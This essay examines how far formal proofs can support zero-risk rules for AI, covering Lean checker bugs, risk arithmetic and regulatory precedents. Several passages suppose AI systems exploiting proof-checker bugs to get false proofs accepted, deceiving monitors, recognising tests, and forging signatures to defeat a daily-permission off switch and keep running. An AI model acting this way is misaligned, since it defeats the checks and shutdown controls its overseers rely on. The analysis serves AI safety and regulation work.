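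Breitner calls this worry theoretical. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, only publicity stunts made to look as if one had. By one account, Kumar's "disproof" was partly a joke to launch his company, which uses a verified checker he helped write.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between Max, a security researcher, and Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living. Max bets that within a year somebody will publish an AI-written Lean proof of an important result that is wrong but passes comparator, and that at least two experienced Lean programmers will discuss it for 48 hours or more before anyone discovers the flaw. Both men expect more soundness bugs and expect some AI to cheat.

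Max says companies want to train AI on mathematics because a checker can mark the answers automatically, but an AI rewarded for every accepted proof may learn to fool the checker, as AIs have learned to exploit other kinds of test. If developers also train it against a monitor that looks for cheating, it may become good at deceiving people. Thomas replies that experts can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and that a trick that survives one kind of inspection tends to show up under another. Kumar's proof supports Thomas, because anyone who looked closely could see the cheating. But Kumar wasn't trying very hard to hide it, and a false proof with 50 million lines would be harder to go through.

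Lean's developers have fixed faults within hours or days, but a fault may have existed long before it was found. The text fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Such faults do limited harm in mathematics, because people can recheck old proofs after each fix and withdraw any that fail. But if a government has already let an AI run because of a false proof, rechecking may come too late. A waiting period between the proof and the AI's release, during which people and other AIs attack both the proof and the checker, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

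Simpler proofs reduce it as well. The certificate for the island's gas plant needs a checker that can add, subtract and compare a few numbers. Such a program can be a page long, without the elaborate definitions where Lean's bugs were. A theorem about an AI's behaviour in general would probably need a richer logic and a larger checker.

### Proofs that rest on conjectures

Some theorems depend on an assumption that mathematicians believe but have not proved. Until October 2026 one of the most widely used was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", each about three variables, and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so 100 variables give about 10³⁰. Cleverer methods than trying every choice have long existed,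 but the hypothesis was that even the best method needs at least

2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number δ above 0.

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI had found, and Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. For example, if the exponent were the square root of n, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. That is still far too many for any computer, but far fewer than the hypothesis allowed once n is large enough. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's proof came with a version that Lean had checked, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

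Computer scientists had used the hypothesis, or a stronger version refuted along with it, to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, they had shown that a much faster way to count the differences between two long texts would refute the stronger version, and had taken this as strong evidence that no such method exists. The theorem is still correct and the problem may well be hard, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to think so.

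If an assumption is refuted, the consequences for a formal proof depend on how the author included it. If it is part of the theorem ("if the hypothesis holds, then S"), the theorem is still true but no longer gives any reason to believe S, like the theorem that assumed demand was both at least 100 MW and at most 80 MW. If the author added it to Lean as a fourth axiom, the damage is worse. Anyone could combine the axiom with the refutation to get a contradiction, and from that prove anything, including that a faulty pump is safe.

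Safety arguments need unproved assumptions whenever they depend on something being too hard for an attacker to compute. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, as one of their nearer-term goals, a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Engineers can prove that the software asks for a valid digital signature every time, but they can't prove that no algorithm is fast enough to forge one, because such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open problem.

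### Cryptography inside the safety designs

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or describe the companies' methods. The companies wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected. *The Record* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

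Guaranteed-safe designs often depend on cryptography, especially where people have to trust a machine they can't see, but the arithmetic in a gatekeeper's certificate and a kernel's check of a proof don't depend on it.

One example is *attestation*, in which a chip signs a statement about which program it is running. A regulator could use it to confirm that a distant data centre runs only certified AI. If somebody can forge the signature, the data centre can run something else and still send a statement that it is running certified AI.

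The secrecy of keys is another unproved assumption. Tegmark and Omohundro want devices to erase their secret keys when somebody tampers with them. With the usual kind of digital signature, anyone can in principle calculate the secret key from the public one, and only the difficulty of the calculation prevents it. An attacker who could do the calculation would get the key without tampering with the device.

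Remote control has the same weakness. Suppose an AI may run only while it receives fresh permission every day, so that people can shut it off by withholding permission. The device typically recognises genuine permission by its digital signature, so an AI that could forge the signature could keep itself running. This danger grows with the AI's ability, since an AI that is good enough at mathematics may find a flaw in the signature algorithm that the people who chose it missed.

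Engineers can replace a weak algorithm, as both companies plan to do in their own systems by the middle of 2027. Replacing it is much harder when it is built into millions of chips, because somebody may have to replace the chips one by one.

Daily permission could avoid the unproved assumption if the regulator and the device each stored the same list of random codes, one for each day, and the device shut the AI down unless it received that day's code. An attacker who hadn't seen the list could only guess, and each guess at a 256-bit code would have about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of being right, however good the attacker was at mathematics. But the list has to stay secret at both ends, and a correct code doesn't show which program the AI's owner is running.

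## How much risk remains once a proof is accepted

After a government accepts a safety proof for an AI, the specification, the world model, the hardware or the proof checker may still be wrong. The *residual risk* is the remaining probability of the harm that the proof was meant to rule out. Whoever decides whether to switch the AI on needs to know this probability.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to combine such doubts when a scientific report puts the probability of a disaster extremely low. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. A catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound and when it isn't, so

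P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X | A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A reported risk of one in a billion is only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. Among a billion such reports, a million would be flawed, and a catastrophe would follow in about a thousand of those cases and in about one of the remaining 999 million. The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the flawed arguments.

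For a safety proof, A means that the whole chain holds: the proof is correct, the machine matches its description, the world matches the model, and the specification covers every catastrophe. If all of that is true, no catastrophe occurs. P(X | A) is then 0, and

residual risk = P(X | not A) P(not A).

If the verifier proves only a bound, such as one in 10,000, the first term can add up to that much again.

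### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence across science about P(not A), the probability that an argument is unsound. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors must be more common than that, because journals don't retract every flawed paper.

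Their most telling case is a safety argument about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same matter. An influential analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the probability given in the analysis. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark, who later co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but anyone able to make the argument must live on a planet that has survived. They repaired the argument and estimated the risk at below one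 in a trillion per year, an estimate that depends on a model of how planets form.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways a risk estimate can fail into errors of calculation, model and theory. A proof checker removes nearly all errors of calculation but no errors of model or theory. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a lithium-7 reaction that greatly increased the yield. Checking the calculations by machine would not have caught the omission.

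### Adding up the parts

The argument fails only if at least one of its parts fails. The probability of that is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(not A) ≤ P(specification wrong) + P(world model wrong) + P(hardware wrong) + P(checker wrong).

The sum double-counts cases where two parts fail together, so it can be too high but never too low. This is true whether or not the failures are independent. P(not A) also can't be lower than the largest of the four probabilities.

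Suppose, using invented numbers, that the specification and the world model each have a 0.01 chance of being wrong, the hardware and the checker each have a 0.0001 chance of failing, and one failure in ten leads to a catastrophe. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the four probabilities, 0.0202, so the residual risk is at most about 0.002, or one in 500. The table shows how this risk changes when one assumption changes.

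| Assumption | P(not A), at most | Residual risk, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.0202 | 0.00202 |
| Checker a thousand times better | 0.0201 | 0.00201 |
| Checker a hundred times worse | 0.0301 | 0.00301 |
| Specification and world model each ten times better | 0.0022 | 0.00022 |
| Other safeguards make a catastrophe ten times less likely after a failure | 0.0202 | 0.000202 |
| Any failure is certain to cause a catastrophe | 0.0202 | 0.0202 |

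Making the checker a thousand times more reliable lowers the risk by about half a percent, but only because the checker was already much more reliable than the specification and the world model. The third row might apply if an advanced AI wrote the proof and looked for soundness bugs to exploit.

The last two rows concern P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest number to estimate. An off switch that does not depend on the proof would lower it. An AI that searches hard for the cheapest plan the proof allows could raise it a great deal, as the island's controller did when it found the one blackout that its meters could not report. A proof could also raise this number if people trusted it so much that they removed other safeguards.

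A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can reduce the doubt that remains about a proof. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, gave three arguments that tiny black holes would not be a danger. They would evaporate; if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge that made them harmless; and if they did neither, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Several safety arguments for an AI could reduce doubt in the same way, but only if they didn't share a specification.

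### When doubt accumulates

These figures treat each part as right or wrong once and for all. A world model can also be right today and wrong next month. Dalrymple and colleagues have a formula for this in a footnote to their 2024 paper. If the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a policy with a proof meets its specification for n steps with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ.

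If the model is correct, the policy gets through each step with probability at least 1 − e, and the guarantee for a run of steps is the product of these probabilities. With e equal to one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9% for a thousand steps, about 90% for 100,000, and about 37% for a million. A controller that made one decision a second would take a million steps in less than 12 days. To keep the guarantee above 99.99% for that long, e would have to be about one in ten billion.

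The 37% is a lower bound. The real probability of avoiding harm may be much higher, because a model can be wrong in ways that do no harm. But e may also rise. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that powerful AI will itself create situations nobody has seen before, so designers should assume that conditions will change. Authorising the AI for short periods doesn't solve this on its own. A thousand periods of a thousand steps is still a million steps, so the lower bound stays at 37% unless the people who renew the permission find and correct the model's errors.

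### Possibly perfect software

Proofs do have one large advantage, which engineers of nuclear power stations came across. The British station Sizewell B has two systems, each of which can shut down the reactor on its own. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that every line was correct, so the requirement was that the system fail no more than once in every thousand times it was needed. The second system is hard-wired and far simpler.

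Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the simpler channel of such a system *possibly perfect*. "Perfect" means that it will never fail in a critical way, however long it runs, and "possibly" means that assessors attach a probability to this claim being wrong. A formal proof is good evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be flawed.

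An ordinary failure rate and a doubt about perfection behave very differently over time. Suppose one machine has a 0.001 chance of failing each year. Over 1,000 years, its chance of failing at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A second machine has a 0.001 chance of containing a fault and otherwise never fails. Its chance of failing over 1,000 years is still at most 0.001, because running it longer doesn't put a fault into it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability of surviving n uses as

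p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ,

where p is the probability that the software has no fault and f is its chance of failing on each use if it has one. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays where it is.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider a critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, or three billion trips in total. Even if the system failed only once in a billion trips on average, it would have a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. Someone who was 90% sure that the software had no dangerous fault could put that chance at 90% or more.

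The advantage lasts only as long as the assumptions hold. The arithmetic in the island's gatekeeper will still be correct in a century, but its assumed demand range of 80 to 100 MW will be wrong once enough islanders buy electric cars. If the second machine's assumptions had one chance in 100,000 of becoming false each year, and a false assumption was enough to cause a failure, its risk of failure over 1,000 years would be about 1.1%, not 0.1%.

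Littlewood and Rushby also show how to combine an unreliable component with one that may be perfect. When two systems are both complex, engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates, because a situation difficult enough to defeat one will often defeat the other. But whether a simple system is perfect doesn't vary from one situation to the next, so a failure of the complex system in a particular situation doesn't make a fault in the simple one any more likely. The chance that both fail is therefore at most the complex system's failure rate times the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

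They add a term C for mistakes that would defeat both systems, such as a wrong safety requirement. With 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for the complex system and 0.01 for the simple one, the result is

0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002.

Improving the two systems would reduce only the second term of this sum. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, which is in effect a permanent allowance for top-level mistakes.

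A gatekeeper is like the simple system, and the AI is like the complex one. If the AI is only unreliable, its mistakes will rarely coincide with a fault in the gatekeeper, so it is fair to multiply the AI's failure rate by the probability that the gatekeeper is imperfect. If the AI is hostile, we have to assume it will propose a catastrophic plan, so its failure rate is 1. The bound is then C plus the probability that the gatekeeper is imperfect, or about 1% with these figures.

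### What testing could show instead

Such low probabilities are hard to measure by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but one failure is far too little data for a good estimate.

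Finding and fixing faults during testing has diminishing returns and doesn't help enough. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) gives an example from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that show up most often are found and fixed first, and the remaining ones may take thousands of years of running to appear.

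Faster computers have since let engineers run far more tests in simulation. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that once there are enough tests, the main doubt is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is right. Test results therefore have their own P(not A), which for an advanced AI includes the chance that the AI recognised that it was being tested.

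Software that has a proof is still worth testing, because being 99% sure that a program is perfect doesn't show how bad it is if it turns out not to be. Bertolino and Strigini mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy it on its first flight in 1996. One realistic test would have revealed the defect.

Rushby and colleagues think that aircraft certifiers already combine the two kinds of evidence implicitly. The checks on the software give certifiers confidence that it has no serious fault. The test flights then only need to provide enough evidence for the first six months of flying with a small fleet, and those months provide the evidence for a larger one. This approach limits the damage if an early failure destroys one aircraft, but it works much less well if the first failure could kill everyone.

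### Why the answer is never exactly zero

A proof could make the residual risk exactly 0 only if P(not A) were 0, or if a failure of the argument could never lead to a catastrophe. Statisticians use *Cromwell's rule*, a principle against giving any claim about the world a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The rule exempts pure logic and arithmetic, so a theorem can have probability 1, but the probability that its assumptions are true of a particular machine must stay below 1.

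The rule is needed because people update a probability by multiplying it by a factor that reflects the evidence. Since 0 times anything is 0, someone who starts at 0 will stay there whatever the evidence. If the officers at Thule had given a false alarm a probability of exactly 0, they would have had to conclude from the radar report that missiles were on the way, even though Khrushchev was in New York.

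Even an argument that a harm is physically impossible can leave some risk, because one of its premises may be false. A pump whose reservoir holds 8 mg can't deliver 10 mg, whatever its software commands. This argument is much better than most because it is short and its premises are easy to check. But if a pharmacist filled the reservoir with a solution of twice the usual strength, the patient could receive 16 mg. Ord and colleagues treat "impossible" as the special case in which P(X | A), the probability of the harm given that the argument is sound, is 0. The overall probability, P(X), can still be above 0.

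An estimate of a very small risk can also be wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning behind it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about the dangers of particle colliders, mentioned probabilities of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. A mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far more likely than that, so the figure is very weak evidence of the actual risk.

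The objection is right that an impossible harm has a probability of 0, whether or not anyone is justified in being certain that it is impossible. A machine could therefore satisfy a literal-zero rule, but its makers would have no way to show that it did.

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that this doesn't make dropping it too risky. They see no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. This argument doesn't apply to advanced AI, because people have described in some detail how it could cause a catastrophe.

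### How far to trust the numbers

Littlewood and Rushby say their probabilities represent assessors' beliefs, not measurements. For a simple, heavily checked component, they consider a probability of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but they admit that nobody has experience making such estimates. The 0.1 for P(X | not A) in the example above has even less support. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on a blog that criticises arguments about existential risk, objects to "manufactured probabilities" used in place of evidence, and the objection is fair here.

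The best remedy would be a record of how often "proved" properties have turned out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting these figures. The studies of verified compilers and distributed systems have since supplied some, but each covers only a few programs. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes to start from the operating history of earlier, similar systems. Even if engineers had built 100 similar systems and none had turned out to be faulty, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of such systems are faulty. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 10,000 are faulty, they would need about 30,000 systems without a fault. No such record exists for world models that cover everything an advanced AI might do.

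Without a track record, people have to rely on expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal, since somebody has to decide and doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues want experts on AI risk to give their estimates through a structured procedure that tests how accurate their judgements usually are and states the uncertainty explicitly.

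Rough numbers can still support some conclusions. Ord and colleagues apply their reasoning to their own paper and suppose, very pessimistically, that it has a 90% chance of being wrong. Even then, the estimate for the risk reported as one in a billion should be about one in ten million, a hundred times higher. Similarly, nobody needs exact numbers to see that improving the checker is a waste of effort while the specification is a hundred times more doubtful.

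Proofs are much less useful for showing that a risk is below a strict limit. Suppose a regulator required a residual risk under one in a million, and one failure in ten led to a catastrophe. P(not A), the probability that something the proof relies on is wrong, would have to be under one in 100,000. Even with perfect hardware and a perfect checker, the specification and the world model could each have only about a one in 200,000 chance of being wrong, if the allowance were split evenly. This is 20 times stricter than the best figure Littlewood and Rushby consider credible for a component simple enough to be perfect.

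## Which zero-risk standards a proof could meet

No proof can currently support a claim that an advanced AI's residual risk is below one in a million, but only some zero-risk standards limit residual risk. Suppose a developer has the best proof imaginable, a theorem that its AI meets a safety specification within a world model, and a checker with no bugs has accepted it. Whether the developer may switch the AI on depends on which of the four readings of zero risk the law follows.

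### Literal zero

Under a literal zero-risk standard, the developer may not proceed even with a proof, because remaining doubt about the specification and the world model always keeps the residual risk above zero.

Everything else people do fails the same test. *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court decision from the D.C. Circuit, repeats calculations by the American cosmetics industry that someone who eats one peanut every 250 days, with the amount of mould poison the FDA permits, runs a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of liver cancer. Someone who spends 1,000 minutes a year in Denver instead of Washington runs a similar risk, because Denver's altitude brings more cosmic radiation. Refusing a technology can be risky too. If the islanders turn down an AI that would have run their grid well, they keep the blackouts it would have prevented.

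Judges have been reluctant to read laws this way. The American Clean Air Act tells regulators to leave "an ample margin of safety", and the same court had held that this did not require a risk-free environment. Regulators had to decide which risks were acceptable.

### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause, often described as a zero-risk law, applies only when an additive has been found to cause cancer. Congress wrote it into the law on food additives in 1958 and the law on colour additives in 1960. The colour version forbids the FDA to approve any dye that it has found "to induce cancer in man or animal".

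In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and argued that the law does not apply to trifles. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals in court.

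The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. Even the red dye was only a ninth as dangerous as the peanuts. They still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had required it to refuse any dye it found to cause cancer, however small the risk. For every other danger, the FDA had to weigh factors such as how much of the dye people would be exposed to.

The panel's estimate served the same purpose as a verifier's bound, and a better proof would not have gotten the dyes approved. Even if the panel had proved its figure of one in 19 billion as a theorem, the FDA would still have had to refuse the orange dye.

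A dye with no finding against it, on the other hand, gets past the clause without any proof. Green No. 5 contained a minute amount of an impurity that caused cancer in test animals, but the dye as a whole had not been found to do so, and in 1984 another appeals court let the FDA approve it. (Such a dye must still pass the general safety review, which is a different test.)

The rule also depends on somebody acting on the evidence. Shaheen recounts in a law review that the FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 but kept allowing it in food. Campaigners petitioned against it in 2022, citing studies in rats, and in January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew its approval for food "as a matter of law". The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization for the Use of FD&C Red No. 3* (2025) that the agency did this despite finding no risk to human health. Food manufacturers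 have until January 2027 to stop using it. According to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026), the FDA cited the clause again when it withdrew permission for certain solvents used in making colour additives.

Congress accepted such a blunt rule partly because it thought little was at stake. Representative James Delaney said that colour additives had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". The court noticed a danger that nobody seems to have mentioned to Congress. A manufacturer who can't use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk may switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of poisoning people in some other way. The same could happen with AI if one bad result forced a company to replace a well-tested system with an untested one.

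The court suggested that the FDA ask Congress for relief. In 1996, Congress relaxed the rule for pesticides by exempting their residues in food from the Delaney Clause and requiring "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" instead. The size of the risk matters under that test, so a proven bound on it would count as evidence.

### What would count as a finding about an AI

The Delaney Clause is workable because tests on rats can show that a substance causes cancer without waiting for cases in people. Nobody could ban an AI after finding that it had caused human extinction, so a no-finding rule for AI would have to name an earlier warning sign, such as an attempt to disable an off switch in a laboratory test. Touzet and colleagues point out that nobody can test directly for loss of control, and that it is very hard to say which observable behaviour indicates it.

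Lawmakers would then have to decide how extreme the tests may be and how many times they may be run. Toxicologists feed rats far more dye than any person would swallow, because they have few animals and little time, and the court accepted this as standard practice. The equivalent for an AI is to put it in contrived situations and repeat them many times. If an AI attacks its off switch once in a million runs, a laboratory has a 95% chance of seeing it happen in three million runs but a 0.1% chance in a thousand, so whether the AI is legal could depend on the laboratory's budget.

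The rule would also get stricter as the tests improved. The cosmetics industry told the court that scientists knew of only four human carcinogens in 1958, but by 1978 they knew of 37, as well as more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Good enough tests would probably reveal some bad behaviour in almost any general-purpose AI, so developers would have a reason not to test unless the law also required testing before approval, as the law on dyes does.

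A proof could help a developer here if the warning sign were simple. If the law banned any AI found to have sent data out of its compartment, for example, running the AI on an operating system proven to keep programs apart would make that finding much less likely. But if a tester did catch data leaving, the ban would apply despite the proof.

### Rules that name the property

A perfect proof satisfies a proof-of-property rule if it proves the property the rule requires. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, traces such government rules back to 1983, when the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, its criteria for computers that handle secrets. For a computer to reach the highest class, its maker had to prove that the design conformed to a formal model of security. In 1986 an advisory council to the British government proposed that proof eventually be compulsory for any computer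 system whose failure could kill more than ten people. A 1991 British military standard demanded formal proof for the most safety-critical software but allowed exceptions.

Current rules mostly require less than a proof of the whole system. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has seven levels of assurance. The highest requires formal descriptions of the security policy and high-level design, and a proof that the design matches its specification, but not a proof of the code. Products that have reached this level tend to be simple, such as data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets developers replace some tests with proofs if they justify the assumptions. The European standard for railway control software "highly recommends" formal proof at its two strictest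 safety levels, and developers who choose another method must explain why.

These rules work because someone has already decided what to prove, and making that decision is now the difficult part. Critics of the Orange Book objected to its model of "security" as well as to its procedures. A list of requirements can also leave out too much. If a law listed only the 20 requirements that the infusion pump's engineers proved, a pump that failed the other 77 could still be approved.

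Lawmakers who want developers to be able to comply will be tempted to require the properties that are easiest to prove, such as that an AI never writes outside its own memory or never exceeds a spending limit. Both rules are worth having, but an AI could obey them and still persuade someone to release a virus. If a law instead required that an AI cause no catastrophe, nobody could comply, because nobody can write that property as a formula.

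The choice is also political, because a proof can't determine whose preferences belong in the specification. Ammann wants the British Safeguarded AI programme to study how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications, and how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

### The chip that was sold as proved

Even when people agree on the list, they can disagree about whether a maker has proved what is on it. In the 1980s, a team of three at a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a fault could kill. They described the chip at four levels of detail, from a specification of what each instruction should do down to the logic gates, and set out to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above it. *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip", and a small company, Charter Technologies,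 bought licences to sell the technology around it.

The proof was not finished. The team's leader, John Cullyer, had proved the link between the top two levels by hand in three weeks. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University spent six months repeating that proof on a machine, which took more than a million steps. She then worked on the next link but stopped after more than seven million steps without finishing it. The designers had checked the lowest link by simulation and by working through cases.

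NASA commissioned a review from Brock and Hunt, two specialists in Texas. Their *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor* (1990) accepted only Cohn's first link as a formal proof. By MacKenzie's account, they concluded that the chip as a whole had been "intensively simulated and informally checked". An Australian company building railway-crossing controls with VIPER threatened to sue, according to a press report that Windley (1990) forwarded by email. In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Sales had been poor, partly because the chip was simple and slow, and Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard.

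Nobody had found a fault in VIPER. The court would have had to decide what "proof" meant, and both sides had a respectable case. Brock and Hunt's colleagues counted only formal proofs. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, replied that most of mathematics is unproven by this definition. The chip's designers had used the kind of argument that mathematicians routinely accept from each other, although some steps in their argument did not meet even that standard.

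Three months after the suit began, the ministry published its standard for safety-critical software, which separated the two meanings. It defined a "Formal Proof" in the strict sense, as a sequence of logical formulas. A "Rigorous Argument" was the kind of reasoning found in scientific journals, and under the standard it could not replace a formal proof.

MacKenzie predicted that once a lot of money depended on a proof about a computer, the losing side would attack the rules of logic it uses. Some logicians reject the rule that every statement is either true or false, and others reject the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Most proof tools use both rules. MacKenzie knew of no case where anyone had yet objected to a proof about a computer on these grounds.

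A law that merely required an AI to be "proved safe" would invite the VIPER dispute again. It would have to state the property to be proved, the description of the AI that the proof is about, the standard of proof and who checks it. If the law named a particular checker, any false proof that the checker accepted would meet the standard. For example, if a law in July 2026 had defined "proved" as "accepted by Lean's kernel", the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have counted as proved under that law.

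### How nuclear designers argue practical elimination

Practical elimination applies to the danger itself, so a developer can't satisfy it by proving some convenient property. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) explains how to apply it. The concept covers accidents that nobody could reasonably contain once they had begun, and that could release a lot of radioactive material or release it too early to protect people nearby.

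The designer first lists possible accidents, working back from the ways the containment building could fail, such as a steam explosion, and forward from every fault that could lead to a severe accident. The list must cover times when the reactor is shut down and the building is open, as well as the pools that hold used fuel. The designer may not drop an item because it seems improbable. The designer then groups similar accidents, and each group needs its own safeguards and its own argument.

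The IAEA prefers arguments from physical impossibility, but says they work only in very specific cases. The laws of nature must rule out the accident, given how the reactor is built. An argument does not qualify if it relies on a pump starting, a valve closing or an operator pressing a button.

For all other accidents, the designer must show with high confidence that they are extremely unlikely. The evidence includes safety margins, safeguards that don't fail together, and computer models checked against experiments. For a large pressure vessel, whose sudden failure nothing could contain, the evidence is the quality of the design, the manufacture and the inspections throughout its life. Calculated probabilities support the case but aren't enough on their own, and a designer who meets a numerical target still has to consider any further safeguards that are reasonably practicable. The designer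 also has to add up the probabilities. Four accidents that each have a one-in-20,000 chance per year have a combined chance of about one in 5,000, which misses a target of one in 10,000 even though each accident meets it separately. Even if the designer shows all this, the power station still needs an emergency plan.

### A narrow AI and a general one

A gatekeeper is an active component, like a valve. It prevents harm only if it works when the AI proposes something dangerous. By the IAEA's standard, then, a proof about a gatekeeper could help show that a harm is extremely unlikely, but not that it is physically impossible. An argument that the harm is impossible would have to rest on the equipment, such as a gas turbine too small to produce more than 80 MW.

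The "extremely unlikely" standard looks achievable for the island's grid controller, where the harm is a day-long blackout. A blackout could follow if the AI proposed a plan that drains the battery, the gatekeeper's computer failed, the wind fell below the range in the model, or a meter misreported the battery's charge. The proof addresses the first cause, and engineers can address the others by familiar means, such as running three computers, studying decades of wind records and installing a second meter of a different make. The backup controller protects against some of the failures they miss. Other engineers could check the list and the evidence for each item. They might still disagree about whether the risk was low enough, but they could identify the source of their disagreement.

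If the harm is human extinction, the argument for this controller is even easier and barely needs a proof, because a controller that can only send a number to one gas plant has no plausible way of killing everyone.

The argument fails for a general AI that can write emails, computer code and laboratory instructions, because it depends on a fixed list of accidents. Touzet and colleagues explain that such a list doesn't work for these systems because developers use them in countless settings, new abilities appear that nobody planned, and the systems can find ways around the rules they are given. A proof can't fill the gaps in the list. Even within nuclear power, the IAEA warns that some of the advice in its guide, which is mainly for water-cooled reactors, may not apply to innovative designs.

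A developer could put a general AI behind the island's gatekeeper, where it too could only propose a number for the gas plant. The argument for the narrow controller would then apply, as long as the AI had no other way to affect the world. But the argument would cover only that use, so it would give no assurance about the same AI connected to the internet.

### Proof as evidence

Recent papers on managing AI risk suggest that regulators should want proofs, but differ on what those proofs would establish. Touzet and colleagues argued in December 2025 that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. They would have regulators require deterministic safety proofs for these harms, which they say would match common practice in other industries. They concede that nobody can currently provide such proofs for advanced AI, and call for urgent research into systems that would make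 them possible.

Their examples from other industries support a weaker claim. A deterministic analysis takes a list of bad situations and checks whether the system survives each one, without estimating how likely they are. Aircraft makers, for instance, must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. This strict requirement doesn't make the probability of a crash zero, because two engines can fail. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight is stricter than most, but its stated goal is "maximum reasonable assurance". These are proof-of-property rules, and the people who wrote them chose the properties after long experience of how planes and submarines fail.

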